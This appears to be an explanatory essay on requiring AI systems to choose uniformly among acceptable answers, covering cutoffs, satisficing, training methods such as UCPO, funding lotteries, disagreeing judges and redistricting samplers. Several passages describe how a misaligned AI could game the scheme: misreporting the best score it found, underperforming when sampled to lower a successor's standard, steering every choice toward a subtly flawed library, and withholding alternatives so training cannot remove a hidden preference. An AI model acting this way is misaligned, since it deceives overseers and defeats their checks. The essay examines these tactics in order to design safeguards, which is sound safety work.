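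Exponential weighting can exaggerate differences on this scale. Suppose people prefer one answer to a decent reference answer 99% of the time, and prefer a second answer to that same reference 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the raw scores make the second answer ten times as likely as the first, relative to the reference distribution. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart. They instead score each answer by the logarithm of the probability that it beats the reference answer, which reduces the factor from 10 to about 1.01.

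With β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so each answer's weight is its reference probability times its probability of being good. If the reference distribution is uniform, this is the same as sampling in proportion to the score, where the score is the probability of being good. So changing the scale of the score can turn one rule into the other.

Percentiles avoid the arbitrary labels. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its percentile among a reference model's answers, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the result. But the percentiles depend on which model supplied the answers, so a mediocre program would rank highly among a weak model's answers.

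### How should overseers set the cutoff?

A fixed score is the simplest cutoff, and the AI cannot move it by changing what it produces. But it doesn't account for how hard the request is. If the best possible answer to a difficult question scores 0.75, a cutoff of 0.8 leaves nothing to choose from. On an easy question, the same cutoff might accept many answers that are much worse than the best.

Overseers could instead accept any answer that scores at least 90% of the best score, or any answer within 0.1 of it. In the example, both rules put the cutoff at 0.9 and accept 110 answers, but changing the scale affects them differently. If the overseers subtract 0.7 from every score, the best score becomes 0.3 and only the ten best answers reach 90% of it, while the 0.1 rule still accepts 110. If they instead double every score, the 90% rule still accepts 110 answers, but the 0.1 rule accepts only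 the ten best.

#### When nobody knows the best answer

Both relative rules depend on the best score, which overseers normally have to estimate by searching. Suppose they draw 100 answers uniformly from the example and set the cutoff 0.1 below the quality of the best one they find. The best answer found has quality 1.0 in about 9% of searches, 0.9 in 54% and 0.8 in 37%. By chance, the same rule could therefore accept 110, 1,110 or 11,110 answers respectively.

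The problem is worse if the AI does the searching. A misaligned AI that knows an answer of quality 1.0 could report that 0.8 was the best it could find. The cutoff would then be 0.7, and the AI would have 13.4 bits of free choice instead of 6.8. The AI could also raise the cutoff by finding an answer that serves its hidden objective and that the scoring program wrongly scores at 1.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, this would be the only acceptable answer, so the AI could give it every time and still satisfy the uniform-sampling requirement.

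Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set such standards for harmlessness and helpfulness. For harmlessness, they compared each answer with variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the model before its final training, and set the standard at an estimate of the score that 85% of its answers fall below. This was a practical choice for improving a model, and it makes sense when nobody suspects the model of manipulating the result. But a model that deliberately gave weak answers when sampled would lower the standard for its successor. Also, in the four-tier example, 90% of all answers have quality 0.7, so the 85th percentile of uniform samples is 0.7 and the cutoff excludes nothing.

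Overseers can take the standard from a source they trust, such as human experts or an older model. Quantilizers use a related idea, drawing from the top part of a fixed reference distribution. The standard will be lower if the trusted source is less capable. If that source finds no answer that scores above 0.8, a tolerance of 0.1 accepts all 11,110 answers.

#### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of trying to find the best one, an approach now known as satisficing. His example is a house seller who counts any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon raises the obvious objection that the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. One of his replies is that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

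The seller can base the acceptance price on the value of waiting. Suppose the seller receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must accept whatever arrives on the third day. That offer will be worth $15,000 on average, so this is the right acceptance price on the second day. A seller who reaches the second day and uses that price can expect $16,000, so this is the right price on the first day. Overseers could set a cutoff for AI answers in the same way, by comparing the current answer with what they would expect from searching further.

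Simon notes that this calculation needs almost complete information about future offers. Without it, the seller can start with a high price and lower it if the offers are disappointing. More generally, he says, a person's aspiration level, the standard for a satisfactory option, tends to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Adjusting the price this way makes sense when selling a house, but it assumes that the buyers' offers don't depend on how the seller adjusts the price. If a misaligned AI supplies the options, it can lower the standard by making good answers seem hard to find.

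Satisficing also doesn't produce a uniform choice. Simon's decision-maker takes the first satisfactory option, so the result depends on the search order. An AI could consider library C first every time and stop there.

Simon's approach extends to answers with several scores, where an answer is satisfactory only if it reaches the required level on each one. Adding the scores together can hide a serious weakness. In an example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, people prefer one answer to the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% of the time on harmlessness. They prefer another answer to the reference 45% of the time on one measure and 99% on the other. The two answers have the same total Bradley–Terry score, but if the judgments are independent, the first has an 81% chance of being good on both measures and the second only about 45%.

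### What does "similar scoring" mean in the game?

In the game between Alice and Bob, the alternative Bob offers has to be "similar scoring". Pfau and Irving's equilibrium result is for yes-or-no rewards, where any two high-reward answers have the same score. With graded scores, the game also needs a numerical threshold for how close two scores must be to count as similar.

Suppose Bob's alternative must score no more than 0.1 below Alice's answer. He then needs to clear only one of the 110 answers that score at least 0.9, because any of them is an adequate substitute for whatever Alice gives. As in the yes-or-no game, both players do best by choosing uniformly, here among the 110. If the margin is 0.2, they choose among 1,110 answers, and if it is 0.3, among all 11,110. An answer is therefore acceptable if it scores within the margin of the best score, so whoever sets the margin decides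 which answers are acceptable.

The result changes if "similar" means within 0.05 in either direction. Bob can then replace an answer only with another from the same tier. He does best by clearing one random answer in each tier, and Alice does best by choosing from the tier with the fewest answers. In the example, that is the top tier, where she wins one game in ten. But if there were also a single answer with a score of 0.3, Alice could always win by giving it, since Bob would have no similar answer to offer. Developers would need a separate reward for quality to prevent this.

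Bob must also be able to find the alternatives. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and he can't produce anything better than 0.8. Alice can then give an answer of quality 1.0 and win no matter what he flags, so she can give the same answer every time. The acceptable set that the game enforces therefore depends on Bob's ability as well as on the margin.

### Picking and choosing

*Picking and Choosing* (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of selecting an option. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when their preferences determine what they take, and they pick when they are indifferent between the options. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a guest offered one candy from a bowl of apparently identical candies. The guest wants a candy but has no reason to take any particular one.

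On this view, random selection is natural within a tier but not across tiers. Someone with no reason to prefer one of the thousand answers of quality 0.8 can pick any of them. But if an answer of quality 1.0 is also available, they have a reason to prefer it, so sampling uniformly from all answers of quality 0.8 or higher needs further justification.

Measurement error can help determine which answers to treat as equally acceptable. If two careful reviewers often differ by 0.1 on the same research plan, a difference of 0.1 is a weak reason to rank one plan above another. But a reviewer might be unable to separate 1.0 from 0.9, 0.9 from 0.8, or 0.8 from 0.7, and still see clearly that 1.0 is better than 0.7. Treating every indistinguishable pair as equal would therefore put plans with any of these four scores in the same set. Overseers avoid this by comparing each answer with a single standard,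 such as the best answer.

The distinction also helps explain exploitable search. According to *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011), a person picks when reasons fail to single out an option and a process unrelated to reasons has to settle the matter. A programmer with no preference among libraries A, B and C may assume the assistant is picking too. If the assistant recommends C because of its flaw, it is choosing, for a reason the programmer doesn't know.

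Stone separates picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss, and uniform sampling is a lottery. Overseers can have a good reason to use one even when they are not indifferent between the answers. For example, they might accept an average quality of 0.81 when 1.0 is available because they don't trust the AI to choose among the ten best answers. That distrust has to be strong enough to justify the loss of quality.

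## How much quality is lost when weaker answers get equal weight?

The quality loss from uniform sampling is the average quality of the answers a system would choose freely, minus the average quality of the answers it gives under the requirement. The baseline is what the system would actually have answered, which may be much worse than the best possible answer. An assistant that already picks acceptable answers more or less at random therefore loses nothing under the requirement.

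Two costs make up the loss. One is the cost of weaker answers, which the overseers accept on purpose when they give every acceptable answer the same weight. The other is the cost of errors. A model that tries to spread its choice widely will also give some answers that are not acceptable. Let *q*₀ be the average quality under free choice, *q*ₐ the average over the acceptable set, *q*ᵤ the average quality of the unacceptable answers that slip through, and *v* the share of the model's answers that are acceptable. Then

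loss = (*q*₀ − *q*ₐ) + (1 − *v*)(*q*ₐ − *q*ᵤ).

Suppose an assistant's answers normally average 0.95 in quality, the acceptable set averages 0.91, and 5% of the assistant's answers become worthless when it tries to choose evenly. Giving weaker answers equal weight then lowers average quality by 0.04, and the errors lower it by about another 0.046.

Every acceptable answer scores at least the cutoff, so giving weaker answers equal weight loses at most *q*₀ minus the cutoff in quality. Nothing is lost if users care only whether an answer passes. Errors do little harm when a verifier checks each answer before anyone uses it, because the model can try again. It needs 1/*v* tries on average, which is barely more than one in this example. Long answers can take many more tries. If a program takes 1,000 steps to write and each step has a 1% chance of ruining it, only about four programs in 100,000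 are acceptable, and the model needs about 23,000 tries on average.

### Tasks with one outstanding answer

Uniform sampling loses the most value when one answer is worth far more than the rest and the system can find it. Suppose 1,000 research plans are acceptable, 999 are worth 1 unit each, and one leads to a discovery worth 1,000. A system that always finds the best plan yields 1,000 units, while a uniform choice yields about 2 on average, a loss of 99.8%. Even a system that finds the best plan only one time in ten yields about 101 units on average, and uniform sampling would lose 98% of that.

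Raising the cutoff doesn't help, because a cutoff high enough to exclude the ordinary plans leaves only one answer. Overseers would have to give up either the discovery or the protection that random choice provides. They could recover part of the value by drawing several plans and testing them all, but a draw of 100 different plans would include the best one only 10% of the time.

These figures assume that the system can identify the outstanding plan. If nobody can identify it in advance, free choice does no better than a lottery, so equal weighting loses no quality. The loss therefore depends on how well the system can rank acceptable answers, and a misaligned system would use that same ability to exploit its free choice.

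### What happens when the temperature rises?

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a model's choices more even, and it shows how doing so can produce errors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured this trade-off using validity and diversity. Validity is the total probability that a model gives to valid answers. Diversity is the effective number of valid answers the model uses, calculated from the entropy of its choice among them, divided by the number that exist. A model that named five of the 50 US states equally often, and no others, would have a diversity of 0.1.

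Researchers asked models to name a random state or write a short string of random digits. Because they could list every valid answer, they calculated the exact probability of each one at every temperature. Higher temperatures made the choice among states more even, but a lot of probability moved to invalid answers before the choice was close to uniform. With digits, the trade-off became steeper as the strings grew from two digits to four.

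At temperature *T*, a model raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one valid token has a probability of 90%, nine other valid tokens have 1% each, and 10,000 invalid tokens share the last 1%.

| Temperature | Favorite | Each other valid token | All invalid tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 2% | 43% |
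| 2 | 8% | 0.8% | 84% |

At a temperature of 2, the most likely valid token is still more than nine times as likely as any other valid token. But most of the output is useless because there are thousands of invalid tokens, even though each one remains very unlikely.

#### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Developers usually deal with this by discarding low-ranked tokens, for example by keeping only the 50 most likely ones. This works if valid tokens rank above invalid ones and the cutoff falls between them. To test these conditions separately, Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave the sampling program the number of valid tokens at each step and had it keep that many from the top. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named states this way, it reached both full validity and full diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens correctly, and ordinary filters failed because they put the cutoff in the wrong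 place. When the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum, the count was no longer enough, because invalid tokens outranked some valid ones.

Open-ended writing has the same problem. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B continued a story that began with "In". The token it ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", while the tokens it ranked 35,007th and 42,273rd led to stories that a judge model scored 10 out of 10. Any cutoff low enough to include those two tokens also includes the one that produced the misspelling.

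Banayeeanzade and colleagues then sampled only from tokens the judge had approved for the first two steps of an answer. The average distance in meaning between answers rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary filter when at least 80% of answers had to be valid. This suggests that models leave out good answers they could have given, but the evidence is modest because the results varied widely between tests and the judge agreed with human labels only about 81% of the time. Larger models did only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first.

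Small losses at each step compound. Suppose an answer has 100 steps at which a filter must discard about a tenth of the valid continuations to keep invalid tokens to 1% or less. If overseers require 90% of complete answers to be valid, the filter can exceed that 1% at only about ten of these steps. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a bound which implies that the model can then produce fewer than one in 7,000 of the valid answers. If it chose evenly among those, each would be at least 7,000 times as likely as under an even choice among all valid answers. The cap on over-weighting would therefore guarantee little unless harmful answers were much rarer than one in 7,000.

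### Can a limited model choose evenly without errors?

A model may also be unable to represent an even choice among the acceptable answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so the first token can affect the last only through the middle one.

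Dymetman looked for the closest match a small model could achieve to a base model's distribution restricted to valid sequences. He measured closeness with a form of KL divergence that heavily penalizes leaving out valid sequences. Across eight random base models, the closest match produced valid sequences only 43% of the time on average.

That target was not uniform, but we can work out the uniform case by hand. For all nine valid sequences to be equally likely, the middle token must carry no information about the first one. The model can then pick the correct last token no more than a third of the time. To produce only valid sequences, it must let each middle token follow only one first token, which limits it to at most three of the nine sequences.

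Ordinary training with a KL penalty made the model's outputs valid more often but less varied. In Dymetman's main example, with a reward of 1 for a valid sequence and β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it gave 000 alone 97% of the time.

A verifier changes which of these models is preferable. If the small model chooses evenly among all 27 sequences, rejection sampling gives an exactly uniform choice among the nine valid ones and takes an average of three tries per answer. A validity of 43% looks terrible in a model whose answers go straight to users, but it would be tolerable in one that only proposes candidates for the verifier to check.

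Large language models can take all the preceding text into account, so they do not have this limitation, but Dymetman cites earlier proofs that even some simple verifiers define targets that no step-by-step model can match. He also gave the small model access to both earlier tokens, which made the target reachable, but strong pressure towards validity still led to collapse. Starting from a model trained under moderate pressure greatly reduced the collapse, so part of the problem comes from the training procedure and developers could avoid it.

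### Training towards equal weight

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, built a training method whose stated goal is the distribution that the uniform-sampling requirement asks for. The method, UCPO, modifies the common training method GRPO. For each query, it aims to maximize

ln *Z* − τ KL(*u* ‖ *q*),

where *Z* is the total probability of correct answers, *q* is the model's distribution among the correct answers, *u* is the uniform distribution over them, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are at most zero. They are both zero only when every answer is correct and all correct answers are equally likely, so this is the only optimum for any positive τ.

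The assistant recommends library A 12% of the time, B 8%, C 60% and something unacceptable 20%, so *Z* is 0.8 and *q* gives A, B and C shares of 15%, 10% and 75%. Without the penalty, training reinforces each correct answer with a weight equal to its share in *q*. The penalty changes that weight to a mixture of the answer's share and an equal share. With τ = 0.5, the weights for A, B and C are 24%, 22% and 54%.

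In a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each answer, each score changes in proportion to the answer's weight minus its current probability. C's score would rise five times as fast as A's without the penalty, but the penalty makes C's score fall while A's and B's rise.

#### Accuracy and diversity

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on about 10,000 competition mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. They report how often a single attempt is correct and how often at least one of 64 attempts is. The table gives averages over the benchmarks.

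| Model | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, UCPO | 64 attempts, GRPO | 64 attempts, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

All correct answers earn the same reward here, so giving weaker ones equal weight loses no reward by construction, and any loss comes from errors. The smallest model lost two percentage points overall on single attempts and 3.6 points on the MATH benchmark. The two larger models lost almost nothing. This is encouraging, but three models of at most 7 billion parameters are too few to establish that the loss disappears as models get larger.

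Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share averaged 0.182 with GRPO and 0.215 with UCPO. Adding a general entropy bonus to GRPO lowered GRPO's average to 0.154, which supports the suspicion that entropy bonuses encourage variety in the wrong places.

Neither measure shows that the models chose evenly. Success in 64 attempts can rise because a model now occasionally solves a problem it used to fail, and a solution can contain new expressions while following the same method. Lochab and colleagues did observe more even choice in an artificial setting with three correct outputs, where they could see every probability.

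UCPO's account of why GRPO collapses treats an answer as a cluster of solutions that share a reasoning strategy, but its training method weights each sampled text by the inverse of that text's own probability. At the optimum, the model would therefore choose uniformly among texts, which would favor whichever strategy can be written in the most ways.

#### Equal weight above a threshold

Developers could apply UCPO to graded scores by counting every answer above a cutoff as correct. They could also adapt the reward in ordinary training with a KL penalty. The optimum of that training weights each answer by its reference probability π₀(*y*) times exp(*R*(*y*)/β). If every acceptable answer earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus of β ln(*k*/π₀(*y*)), for some constant *k*, the reference probability cancels out and all acceptable answers become equally likely.

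With the assistant's current probabilities as the reference, β = 0.1 and *k* = 0.6, library C earns no bonus, A earns 0.16 and B earns 0.20. At the optimum, each of the three libraries has a probability of almost exactly a third, and unacceptable answers come up about five times in a million. The bonus grows slowly as answers become rarer. An acceptable answer that the reference model gives once in a billion tries would need a bonus of about 2.0, twice the reward for being acceptable.

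Sinha and colleagues describe a compromise that adds a KL penalty to their method, inverse probability scaling. If every passing answer earns the same reward, a weak penalty leaves those answers nearly equally likely, and a stronger one shifts probability back towards the ones most likely under the reference model.

All of these methods ignore how far an answer exceeds the cutoff, so reaching their optimum would impose the full cost of weaker answers.

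### What do research funders lose by drawing lots?

Some research funders set a minimum quality and choose uniformly at random among all proposals above it. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing so in 2013, and others, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, have followed, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025).

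The usual reason for choosing proposals by lottery is that reviewers cannot reliably tell good proposals from slightly better ones. If so, a lottery loses less quality than the scores suggest. In a simple model where half of the variation in scores is reviewer error, a 0.1 difference in score between two proposals corresponds to an expected difference of only 0.05 in true quality, so a lottery that lowers the average score by 0.1 lowers average true quality by about 0.05.

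Even when quality is uncertain, however, a lottery does not improve expected quality over the best available selection. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who knows the probabilities linking review scores to true quality can always do at least as well without a lottery. A lottery's expected value is an average of the expected values of the selections it might make, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Randomness therefore needs a justification other than expected quality, such as protection against the worst case.

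#### Selection probabilities when scores are uncertain

Goldberg and colleagues' method, MERIT, gives each proposal a range of possible quality instead of a single score, for example from its lowest review to its highest. If one proposal's range lies entirely above another's, that proposal is better. If the ranges overlap, either could be better. MERIT then chooses selection probabilities that maximize the expected number of truly top proposals funded, assuming the true ranking is the least favorable one the ranges allow.

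Suppose plan P has a range of 0.8 to 1.0, Q has 0.7 to 0.9, R has 0.6 to 0.85, and S has 0.5 to 0.75. P is certainly better than S, and no other pair is settled. If the funder can support only one plan, P, Q and R could each be the best. In the worst case, the best plan is whichever of the three the funder is least likely to pick, so the funder should pick each with probability one third. Alice made her rarest answer as common as possible for the same reason.

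For a task that needs one answer, the method therefore counts an answer as acceptable if no other answer is certainly better. This means the top of its range must be at least as high as the bottom of every other range. In this example, an answer is acceptable if the top of its range is at least 0.8.

With money for two plans, MERIT always funds P and tosses a coin between Q and R. An ordinary lottery among all four could fund S and reject P, although everyone agrees that P is better. Goldberg and colleagues think funders and applicants would find this unacceptable.

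A small change in one range can also turn an ordinary lottery into a fixed selection, or the reverse. MERIT avoids this extreme instability when at least two proposals win and at least two lose, but the guarantee does not cover choosing a single winner, which is what an AI assistant usually does. If the assistant could get reviewers to place one answer's range above all the others, that answer would be the only acceptable one.

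#### The simulated loss

The quality lost in a real lottery is hard to measure because funders have no agreed way to judge how good their selections were, and review scores predict later citations poorly. Goldberg and colleagues instead used synthetic data based on reviews from the Swiss National Science Foundation and two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Under a standard model of reviewer error, MERIT selected about as many of the truly best proposals on average as existing methods did. It did much better than choosing the highest-scoring proposals when the true ranking was the least favorable one.

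This suggests that a lottery limited to proposals that are hard to rank loses little quality. But the measure only counts how many of the top proposals the funder selects, so missing a world-changing project counts the same as missing the last one to qualify. The result therefore does not show that lotteries lose little quality when one proposal is worth a thousand others.

### Would more varied answers be safer?

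None of these experiments included a model with a hidden objective, so their gains in diversity do not measure safety, but there is a theoretical connection between uniform sampling and safety. Lochab and colleagues prove that if up to *s* of the *n* correct answers become unusable, a uniform choice preserves the most probability in the worst case, 1 − *s*/*n*. The same proof shows that if those *s* answers are instead harmful, and nobody knows which ones they are, uniform sampling gives the lowest worst-case chance of harm.

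Whether that protection is worth the lost quality depends on how likely the AI is to be misaligned. Let *p* be that probability, *h* the harmful share of the set, and *D* the damage from one harmful answer, in the same units as quality. Suppose a misaligned AI with free choice always gives a harmful answer and an aligned one never does. Free choice causes expected damage of *pD*, while uniform sampling causes *hD* whether or not the AI is misaligned. The requirement is worthwhile only if the quality loss is less than (*p* − *h*)*D*. With *p* = 1%, *h* = 0.1% and *D* = 10, the loss must be less than 0.09.

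If the harmful share exceeds the probability of misalignment, the requirement does more harm than good under these assumptions, because it stops an aligned AI from avoiding harmful answers. But an aligned assistant may not know about the flaw in library C. If it would have picked harmful answers at the rate *h* anyway, the requirement doesn't make it pick them more often, and the acceptable quality loss rises to *p*(1 − *h*)*D*. These formulas also treat each answer separately, so they undervalue protection against a flaw that becomes much more damaging when ten thousand systems share it.

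The kind of diversity also matters. An assistant could use more new expressions in its solutions, or tell stories that differ more in meaning, and still import library C in every program. UCPO reinforces correct answers that the model rarely gives, so it might weaken a habit of choosing C if the model sometimes recommends A or B during training. But it can only reinforce answers that appear. If a model recommends A once in a thousand tries and training samples 16 answers to each query, more than 98% of these sets of 16 won't include A. A misaligned model that recognized it was being trained could make its preference for C very hard to remove by almost never offering anything else.

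## What if competent people disagree about what is acceptable?

Competent judges often give different verdicts on the same answer, which leaves overseers with several candidate acceptable sets. For example, three of five programmers reviewing a date module might accept it while the other two reject it. The split could come from error, disagreement or vagueness.

A reviewer who rejects the module because she thinks it mishandles leap years is making an error if a test shows that it handles them correctly. She will change her verdict once she sees the test. Two reviewers disagree if they know the same facts but apply different standards. One might refuse any library that a single volunteer maintains, while the other considers that risk acceptable. More testing won't settle this. If the instructions ask for "readable" code without defining the word, they are vague, and even a single reviewer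 could reasonably give either verdict. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates vagueness from ambiguity, where the instructions give too little context to show what their author meant. Clearer instructions can reduce both, but they won't resolve real disagreement.

Asking the same judge twice helps to tell these cases apart. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how often language models contradict their own earlier ratings. When a judge's two ratings differ, the difference doesn't come from disagreement between judges, but the repeat alone doesn't show whether the judge made a mistake or found both ratings reasonable. We assume for now that the judges make no errors and have no aims of their own.

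### Rules for combining judges

Suppose five judges review 1,000 answers, and each accepts 60% of them independently of the others. If one acceptance is enough, an answer is excluded only when all five reject it, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so about 990 answers remain. If a majority must accept, about 683 remain. If all five must accept, about 78 remain (0.6⁵, or about 8%).

Real judges are not independent, because they respond to the same strengths and weaknesses in an answer and may have learned their standards from the same teachers or textbooks. The table compares the independent judges with three other panels whose members also each accept 60% of the answers.

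| Rule | Independent | Strong and weak answers | Two schools | Identical judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge accepts | 990 | 916 | 840 | 600 |
| A majority accepts | 683 | 577 | 600 | 600 |
| All judges accept | 78 | 296 | 360 | 600 |

In the second panel, half of the answers are strong and half are weak. Each judge accepts a strong answer 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. In the third panel, three judges belong to one school of thought and two to another. Members of a school always agree, and the two schools decide independently. Overseers who assumed that all the judges decide independently would expect requiring unanimity to leave 78 answers, but it would leave about four times as many.

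The two-schools panel also shows how a set can reflect one group's view. Under majority rule, the three judges from the larger school decide every case, regardless of how the other two vote. Under unanimity, one very strict judge can have similar power. If four judges accept 900 answers each and the fifth accepts 50, the set can contain at most 50 answers.

#### Wide and narrow sets

If the judges decide independently, the widest set leaves the AI about 10 bits of free choice and the narrowest about 6.3. The widest set contains 307 answers that most of the judges rejected, so a uniform draw from it returns one of these 31% of the time. Requiring unanimity avoids this, but fewer answers pass as the panel grows. Ten independent judges would all accept about six of the 1,000 answers, and twenty would usually have no answer they all accept.

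Requiring unanimity, like setting a cutoff on quality, narrows the set, which can raise or lower the chance of choosing an answer with a hidden flaw. If only the panel's security specialist can see the flaw, her veto keeps the answer out. But if nobody can see it, the answer stays in the smaller set and is chosen more often.

Overseers can use different rules for different criteria. They could let any single reviewer veto an answer on security grounds but decide style by majority vote.

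### Asking for every reasonable verdict

All these rules count verdicts, and the count depends on how overseers ask for them. A reviewer who must choose between "accept" and "reject" will pick one even if she thinks both are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this format, called forced choice, with response sets, in which a rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

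Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers accept an answer and 40 reject it. If each reviewer thinks only one verdict is reasonable, then 60 find acceptance reasonable. But the same split could arise if 20 reviewers think only acceptance is reasonable, and the other 80 think both verdicts are and choose by tossing a coin. In that case, all 100 find acceptance reasonable, and 80 find rejection reasonable too.

If the rule is that every reviewer must find acceptance reasonable, the answer fails with the first group and passes with the second, even though both groups made the same forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that raters have an option for every combination of reasonable verdicts. For a yes-or-no task, it is enough to add a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" apply.

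Their experiments tested the use of forced-choice ratings to select a language model as a judge, with nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh on the toxicity task under forced choice, but Mistral Small came first when measured against response sets.

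Guerdan and colleagues used people's forced choices from existing datasets instead of collecting response sets from people. They assumed that a certain share of the raters who chose the negative option would also have found the positive one reasonable, and they varied that share. For the models, they could estimate it by asking for both a forced choice and a response set, and on one task it ranged from 10% to 53%. So the experiments show how badly forced choice can mislead if people and models resolve unclear cases differently, but they don't establish how people resolve them.

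In the same simulations, only 100 items had to be rated in both formats to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

For an acceptable set, the corresponding question is "Which of these answers could you reasonably accept?" If five reviewers each name only the best library, they will produce at most five names, even if fifty libraries would be acceptable. Someone must still decide how to treat answers that a reviewer could reasonably either accept or reject. Guerdan and colleagues leave this decision to whoever uses the ratings. For instance, a content moderator might want to remove every comment that could reasonably be read as toxic.

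### Prediction sets when experts disagree

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of labels that probably includes the correct one. Developers take calibration cases whose correct labels they know and record the model's score for each correct label. They then set a cutoff that about 90% of those scores reach. With 99 cases, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest score. For a new case, the method returns every label that scores at or above the cutoff. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct label.

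This guarantee depends on where the calibration labels came from. In many datasets, experts vote on each label, which hides any disagreement. If six of ten dermatologists diagnose eczema and four diagnose psoriasis, the recorded label is eczema. A set containing only eczema then counts as correct, even though it omits psoriasis.

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) calibrated prediction sets for skin conditions on voted labels to reach 72% coverage. When they compared the sets with the experts' own annotations, coverage fell short by 10% on average. Collecting more opinions would probably not have helped, because experts often continue to disagree about such cases.

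Their solution preserves the disagreement among the dermatologists, each of whom had ranked the plausible conditions, with ties allowed. A condition gets a weight of 1 for first place, a half for second and a third for third, and tied conditions split the weight of their place equally. Suppose one dermatologist ranks eczema first, with psoriasis and ringworm tied for second, and another ranks psoriasis first and eczema second. The totals are 1.5 for eczema, 1.25 for psoriasis and 0.25 for ringworm, which give shares of 50%, 42% and 8%. Stutz and colleagues draw several labels for each case at random in proportion to these shares and calibrate on the draws, which closed the gap in coverage.

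The usual guarantee assumes that the calibration examples are interchangeable, and using several labels for one patient breaks that assumption. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that Stutz and colleagues' method guarantees coverage of 1 − 2α where the ordinary method would guarantee 1 − α, so a set designed for 90% coverage is guaranteed only 80%. The paper replaces the p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid when averaged.

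Overseers should be careful about sampling uniformly from such a prediction set, because it is supposed to include the correct answer but can also include wrong ones, and uniform sampling requires every member to be acceptable. If the set contained eczema, psoriasis and ringworm, a uniform draw would return ringworm a third of the time, although the experts gave it a weight of only 8%. The coverage guarantee also concerns what experts would say about a case, and they could all be wrong.

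### Electoral districts in the United States

American courts have faced a large, public dispute of this kind. States combine small geographic units, such as counties or precincts, into districts that each elect one representative. Whoever draws the map has an enormous number of lawful plans to choose from and can gerrymander, which means picking a plan to help a party or weaken a group of voters.

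Experts detect gerrymandering by using computers to draw many district plans that satisfy the legal criteria, then comparing the enacted plan with them. If the enacted plan gives one party nine seats and only 3 of 10,000 sampled plans do the same, the legal criteria alone are unlikely to explain the result. The legislature still draws the map, and random sampling is used only to check it.

#### Why does a uniform draw give contorted districts?

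The simplest comparison set contains every plan whose districts are connected. *Complexity and Geometry of Sampling Connected Graph Partitions* (Najt, DeFord and Solomon, 2019) proves that no efficient method can sample uniformly from this set for every map, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The proof adapts Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani's argument about sampling loops in a network of one-way streets. Each way of splitting a flat map into two connected districts corresponds to a closed loop, so an efficient method for sampling these plans uniformly would also sample loops uniformly. The problem is just as hard if both districts must contain the same number of units.

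Even a perfect sampler would produce a poor comparison, because there are far more ways to draw a long border than a short one. *A Uniformly Random Solution to Algorithmic Redistricting* (2024) reports experimental evidence that the number of connected plans grows exponentially with the length of their borders. If each extra unit of border doubled the number of plans, there would be about a million times as many plans with 20 more units. Nearly every draw would then have districts that wound across the whole state, and an ordinary map would look like an extreme outlier even if nobody had gerrymandered it.

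One remedy is to multiply a plan's weight by some factor λ, less than 1, for each unit of border. In the doubling example, a λ of 0.5 exactly cancels the growth in numbers. A slightly larger λ still favors the longest borders, and a slightly smaller one favors the shortest. This is similar to how a small change in β moved most of the draws from one quality tier to another. Najt and colleagues find such abrupt changes in the sampled plans. They also prove that sampling remains intractable in the worst case for any fixed λ up to 1.

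#### How did the samplers change?

Many studies used a method called the flip walk. It starts from an existing plan, then repeatedly picks a unit at random and moves it to a neighboring district if every district stays connected. On suitable maps, every plan becomes equally likely if the walk continues long enough.

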